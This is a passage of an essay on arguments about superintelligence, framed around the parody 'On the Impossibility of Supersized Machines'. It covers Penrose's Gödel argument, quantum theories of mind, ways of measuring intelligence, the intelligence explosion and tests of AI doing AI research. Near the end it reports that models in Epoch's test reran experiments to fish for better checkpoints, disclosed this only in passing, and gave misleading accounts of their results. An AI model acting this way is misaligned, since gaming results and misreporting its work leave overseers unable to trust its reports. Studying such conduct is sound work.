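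The parody does exaggerate the gap between the two senses. "Larger than life" has nothing to do with volume, whereas understanding and performance usually go together in people. But the claim that machines need conscious understanding to perform well at certain tasks would need its own evidence, and Searle assumes the opposite in his story.

Alan Turing had already dealt with a similar objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, we could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. With people, he said, we normally avoid the difficulty by the polite convention that everyone thinks. He suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet, for instance by asking whether "a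 spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and seeing whether its answers held up. Turing acknowledged that consciousness was mysterious, but he doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before finding out what machines could do.

Some writers maintain that no machine will ever be conscious. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that mathematics can't model will or consciousness, and that a program is at best a partial emulation of a mind, as a weather forecast is of the weather. Rapaport holds that some emulations are the real thing, especially emulations of information processing. A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm gets nobody wet. *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) argues that no computer can run awareness because awareness is not an algorithm, and cites the unsolved hard problem in support. But an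 unsolved problem doesn't favour either answer, and people have conscious children without having solved it.

Whether a machine has experiences is still a real question, and the joke about largeness doesn't help answer it. Two systems could perform equally well even if only one of them could suffer, and that difference should greatly affect how we treat them.

### Gödel's theorem

The seventh mock proof starts from quantum mechanics. A particle may have no definite position until someone measures it, and physicists disagree about what makes something a measurement. "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" proposes that the answer is largeness. It then brings in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, two formulas and a kind of set that is "large enough to contain" itself. It says that the rest is too technical for a general audience and concludes that supersized machines cannot be made.

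The formulas are real mathematics, but they have nothing to do with the size of machines. The first defines a quantum Stratonovich integral, which adds up the effect of random noise on a system. You divide time into short steps and multiply the noise in each step by the average of a quantity g at the step's start and end. The second formula gives the difference between multiplying by g before the noise and after it, since the order can matter in quantum mechanics. The order makes no difference for the value of g at the start of a step, but it does for the value at the end, which already depends on the noise in that step. The formula contains a ½ because the end value counts for half of the average. The researchers never define two of the symbols, and the sign of the result depends on a convention they don't mention.

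*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* states Gödel's theorem almost correctly. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it can prove or refute every statement in its language. If a formal system can express elementary arithmetic, and a computer could list its theorems, it can't be both consistent and complete. The parody omits the condition about listing, which *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) includes. The condition matters because you could take every truth of arithmetic as an axiom and get a consistent and complete system, but no computer could list those axioms.

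For each such system F, Gödel constructed a sentence G(F) that is true exactly when F can't prove it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument:

1. Suppose a machine could prove exactly what a certain mathematician can. Its theorems would be those of some formal system F.
2. The mathematician reasons soundly, so F is consistent.
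3. F therefore can't prove G(F), and G(F) is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that F can't, which contradicts step 1.

The standard reply is that step 4 assumes too much. The mathematician can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician must establish that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F can't prove its own consistency, so a mathematician who was F couldn't prove it either. Feeling sure that F is consistent isn't enough, as Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, trusted his axioms until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them.

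Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that the procedures behind their settled beliefs "ought all to be knowable". He also offered a version that doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Suppose I am F, he reasoned. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F". G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by assuming that I am F, and F′ should capture that reasoning. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his conclusion, "I cannot be F after all". Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is the assumption "I know that I am sound", which he showed leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

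Giving up soundness is easier. Turing observed that the argument from Gödel's theorem applies only to machines that never make errors, and added, "But this is not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009). *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) reaches the related result, without using Gödel's theorem, that at least one person can't be both computable and, in a specific technical sense, sound. Anyone who thinks that people are fallible machines can accept that result.

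The mathematics of 2026 bears only indirectly on Penrose's claim. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP have versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, and AI was also used that month to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Machines can evidently find deep proofs that had eluded generations of mathematicians. But a proof that Lean accepts is a derivation inside a formal system, and Penrose's argument concerns truths that a given system can't prove, so no number of such proofs could refute him. The proofs do make his conclusion matter less in practice, because the truths he says machines can't reach are a small part of what mathematicians want to know, and Bostrom's definition leaves room for such exceptions.

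### Quantum mechanics in the brain

If minds can do what no computer can, something in the brain must make that possible. Penrose proposed that microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, act as quantum computers. The seventh mock proof pairs Gödel with quantum mechanics, so Penrose is the obvious candidate for its target. One of the parody's co-authors had already published a case against him.

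A quantum computer relies on superpositions, in which a system is in several states at once. Contact with the surroundings destroys them, a process called decoherence. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark 1999, published in *Physical Review E* in 2000) calculated how quickly this would happen in a brain. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside its membrane, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule is enough to destroy an ion's superposition over that distance. The calculated decoherence times ranged from 10⁻²⁰ seconds for neurons to 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules, while the brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Even the longest decoherence time is ten billion times shorter than the fastest of these processes.

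Penrose's collaborator Stuart Hameroff and two colleagues objected in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had modelled the wrong situation, and that corrected decoherence times are in line with the brain's timescales. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) then found a mistake about the temperatures at which their criticism applied. In 2000 the physicist Henry Stapp published a reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper, saying that his own quantum theory of mind relied on rapid decoherence and so was unaffected. Tegmark's calculation is therefore strong evidence against Penrose's mechanism but not against every quantum theory of the mind, and it does not affect the argument from Gödel's theorem.

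Suppose, though, that Penrose is right about both the theorem and the microtubules. Then no ordinary computer could do everything a brain does. Engineers could still try to build a device that used the same physics, and his argument doesn't show that they would fail.

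## Is size a fair stand-in for intelligence?

Defenders of the arguments that *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* parodies can object that size is the wrong comparison for intelligence. One reason is that people were already familiar with machines larger than humans, such as cranes, but in 2017 nobody had seen a superintelligent machine.

The parody depends on that difference because it needs a conclusion that everyone knows is false. But the argument is faulty whether or not large machines exist. Ten thousand years ago, no machine was larger than a person. Arguing that none ever could be, because people can stand on each other's shoulders, would have been just as bad then, though harder to refute.

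The complaint identifies one argument that the parody can't copy. In 2017 a sceptic could argue that sixty years of trying to build thinking machines had produced none that came close to a human in general ability, and that this was some reason to expect more failures. If you replace intelligence with size, the premise becomes false, because machines larger than humans already exist. How strongly the track record supported the sceptic depended on how fast the machines were improving. The parody provides no evidence about that, and it doesn't make superintelligence any more likely.

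### Measuring minds

A better complaint is that intelligence is harder to measure than size. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Any single score would depend on how much each type of task counted. A system might score 3.56 under one scoring method, but another method, about equally plausible, would always give a very different result.

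The same is true of size, as the comparison between a person and a fishing rod showed, but measures of size go together more closely. If you double every dimension of an object, it becomes twice as long and eight times as heavy, so something much longer than a person is usually much heavier too, and fishing rods are the exception. That is why it is easy to find machines that exceed us on every ordinary measure of size. Skill at chess has no similar connection to skill at counting coffee mugs.

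Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman at some things, worse than us at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. Recent test results fit this description. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

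The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and all four variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer, with 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

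The exam probably makes models look worse than they would on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Still, *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions, also found that models were consistently weak at tasks people do easily. With text, the human lead is disappearing. The SimpleBench team used to say that ordinary people beat every model on its test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, but has now crossed out that claim, although its human score of 83.7% came from only nine people.

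Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against reading too much into odd failures, since we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. They also predict that humans will keep some advantages as long as brains and AI systems are built so differently, which makes a system that beats us at virtually everything much less likely than a brilliant but uneven one. The exam only partially supports this prediction. When one success in four tries was enough, the top five models managed every family of questions, so their remaining failures look more like unreliability than a missing ability. Engineers may be able to make AI more reliable without making it more like a brain.

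Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace such disputes to a deeper disagreement. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, expressed the idea in a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is how well the agent does in that environment, and w(μ) is the environment's weight. Adding up the weighted results over all environments gives a single number, much as one might add up weighted measures of size.

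Pluralists think intelligence consists of many abilities, each of which makes sense only in its own surroundings. Desert ants find their way home over featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, a method that would work badly in a forest. Some birds remember where they have hidden thousands of seeds. A strict pluralist thinks it is a mistake even to ask which of these animals is more intelligent.

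Size is a decent stand-in for intelligence if the realists are right, but a poor one if the strict pluralists are. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that strict pluralism has a drawback, because the word "intelligence" no longer distinguishes anything if it covers every strategy that helps a creature survive. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful to study, including how dangerous a system is to other agents. People who worry about superintelligence most want to know how dangerous it would be, and pluralism doesn't answer that. Pluralists tend to expect many separate dangers in different areas of life instead of one superintelligence, but one mind may be able to harm another even if nobody can rank the two.

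In an essay on his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly compared intelligence to physical powers, a comparison that suits pluralists better than size does. He wrote that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun us, outlift us and cut more precisely than we can, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. He expected AI to turn out the same way.

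Physical powers are a better analogy, because they are abilities and, as with mental abilities, it's possible to have some without the others. But the analogy isn't very reassuring, because machines transformed physical work without any one of them being best at everything. A tractor can't climb stairs, yet in rich countries tractors and other machines have replaced most farm labour. If AI follows the same path, many systems together could do most of the mental work that people now do, even if no single system ever meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

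Intelligence may not follow the same path as size, either. Bolting a sewing machine to a crane makes both work worse. But one program can call another, so a language model that plays chess badly can run a chess engine. The fact that no single machine can do everything is therefore a much weaker limit for software than for physical machines.

### The arguments it left out

The parody's targets were also easy, since few critics said superintelligence was strictly impossible. The footnote about seatbelts is a joke about the difference between "impossible" and "unlikely soon".

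A real example of this gap appeared in late 2017, when the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* gives the title of Chollet's essay as "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* appears to be the same essay under a milder title, so Chollet seems to have softened the claim after publishing it.

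In *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017, Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but thought nothing in it came close to establishing an impossibility. He considered Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side.

Aaronson particularly disliked Chollet's use of the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that no method of solving problems beats brute-force search when you average over all possible problems. That average includes a vast number of problems with no pattern to learn from, unlike the problems people care about. Chollet's argument can also be parodied. People do no better than snails when you average over all possible problems, so if the theorem ruled out machines smarter than people, it would also rule out people smarter than snails.

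His other points are harder to dismiss. He argued that our environment, not our brains, now limits what we can achieve, and that most human intelligence is stored in our civilization. As evidence, he said that people of extraordinary intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things. Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Chollet also complained that believers in an explosion regard intelligence as a kind of superpower. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. That is true, but chimpanzees also lack our civilization, which was partly Chollet's point. We also can't infer from the gap between them and us how much a mind would gain from being smarter than ours.

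Size offers a good example of diminishing returns of this kind, though none of the seven mock proofs is about them. When you double every dimension of a machine, it becomes eight times heavier, but the cross-section of its legs grows only fourfold, so each square centimetre has to carry twice the load. If you keep doubling, the legs eventually break. This is a sound argument against machines of unlimited size, but the limit it sets is far above human size. Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence must be finite because every physical quantity is, and asked how we know that we aren't already at the maximum. We can't tell from finiteness alone whether we are.

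Kelly's objection about experiments is stronger. He called the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, he wrote, and cells need time to respond to a treatment. Simulations help, but they run faster than the processes they model only because they leave something out. AI's most striking results of 2026 are consistent with this, because they came in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory. The objection is about the speed of progress, however, and Kelly himself expected AI to accelerate discovery significantly.

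He also thought that very humanlike thought at a useful speed would require something very like brain tissue, and that it would then be cheaper to make a human. A superintelligence needn't think like a human, so this doesn't rule one out. But progress could still become too expensive to continue, or take much longer than enthusiasts expect, and the parody gives no reason to think either outcome less likely.

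### A size explosion

People who doubt superintelligence can write parodies too. Here is an invented one, modelled on Good's argument:

*Let an ultralarge machine be a machine far larger than any human. Large machines are good at heavy construction, and building a large machine is heavy construction, so an ultralarge machine could build a larger one. That machine could build one larger still. There would then unquestionably be a "size explosion", and the first big crane would be the last thing that people ever needed to build.*

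Large machines have been around for well over a century without an explosion in size, even though they help to build larger ones. Construction crews, for example, routinely use one crane to put up another.

The parody weakens any argument that goes straight from "it could build a better one" to "there would be an explosion". Good's passage, with its "unquestionably", comes close to doing so. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each redesign adds and how long it takes. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Their total never reaches 20, even though every machine designs a better one. If each redesign adds 10 points and takes a year, ability grows steadily. An explosion requires the gains to get bigger or the steps to get faster. For example, if each redesign adds 10 points, but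 the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, then on paper there is no limit to how much ability could grow in two years.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the related argument that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it is a single quantity. Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion can avoid this problem by predicting growth in something narrower, such as the speed of AI research.

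The parody doesn't undermine an argument that includes evidence about how big the steps are. Its analogy is also imperfect. A large bus can't build anything, but designing an AI system is intellectual work, so a system that was better at all intellectual work would be better at designing AI systems. Superintelligence might also arrive without an intelligence explosion. MIRI's reply to Chollet notes that Go programs had recently improved very quickly without anything like self-improvement, and human engineers might likewise reach superintelligence on their own.

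Researchers have begun to measure how well AI can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen that technique.

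On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Newer models that apparently remembered the published technique did not fully match it either. In a separate experiment by Prime Intellect, also without internet access, no run produced a fundamentally new method.

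These results are evidence that AI could not yet run the loop by itself in mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about 2027, because Epoch used only one technique for comparison and Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast". AI already helps people build AI, much as cranes help people build cranes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports one case in which a model did much of the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight.

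Ben Garfinkel, the parody's lead author, later examined the arguments on his own side. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), he argued for measured scepticism about how much AI risk should influence what people do now. In a 2020 interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he discussed the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else in the world. If progress is smooth instead, people should meet milder versions of the dangers first and have a chance to deal with them. Garfinkel now directs GovAI, a research organisation. His profile there, *Ben Garfinkel*, features a paper on having outsiders check whether AI companies comply with their own safety frameworks.

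Epoch's findings fit smooth progress better than the "brain in a box" scenario, since smooth progress would produce intermediate stages, such as a model that achieves 15% of a human result. But smooth progress can still be fast, and it gives people time to react only if they can tell how far it has gone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The models in Epoch's test also gave misleading accounts of their own results.
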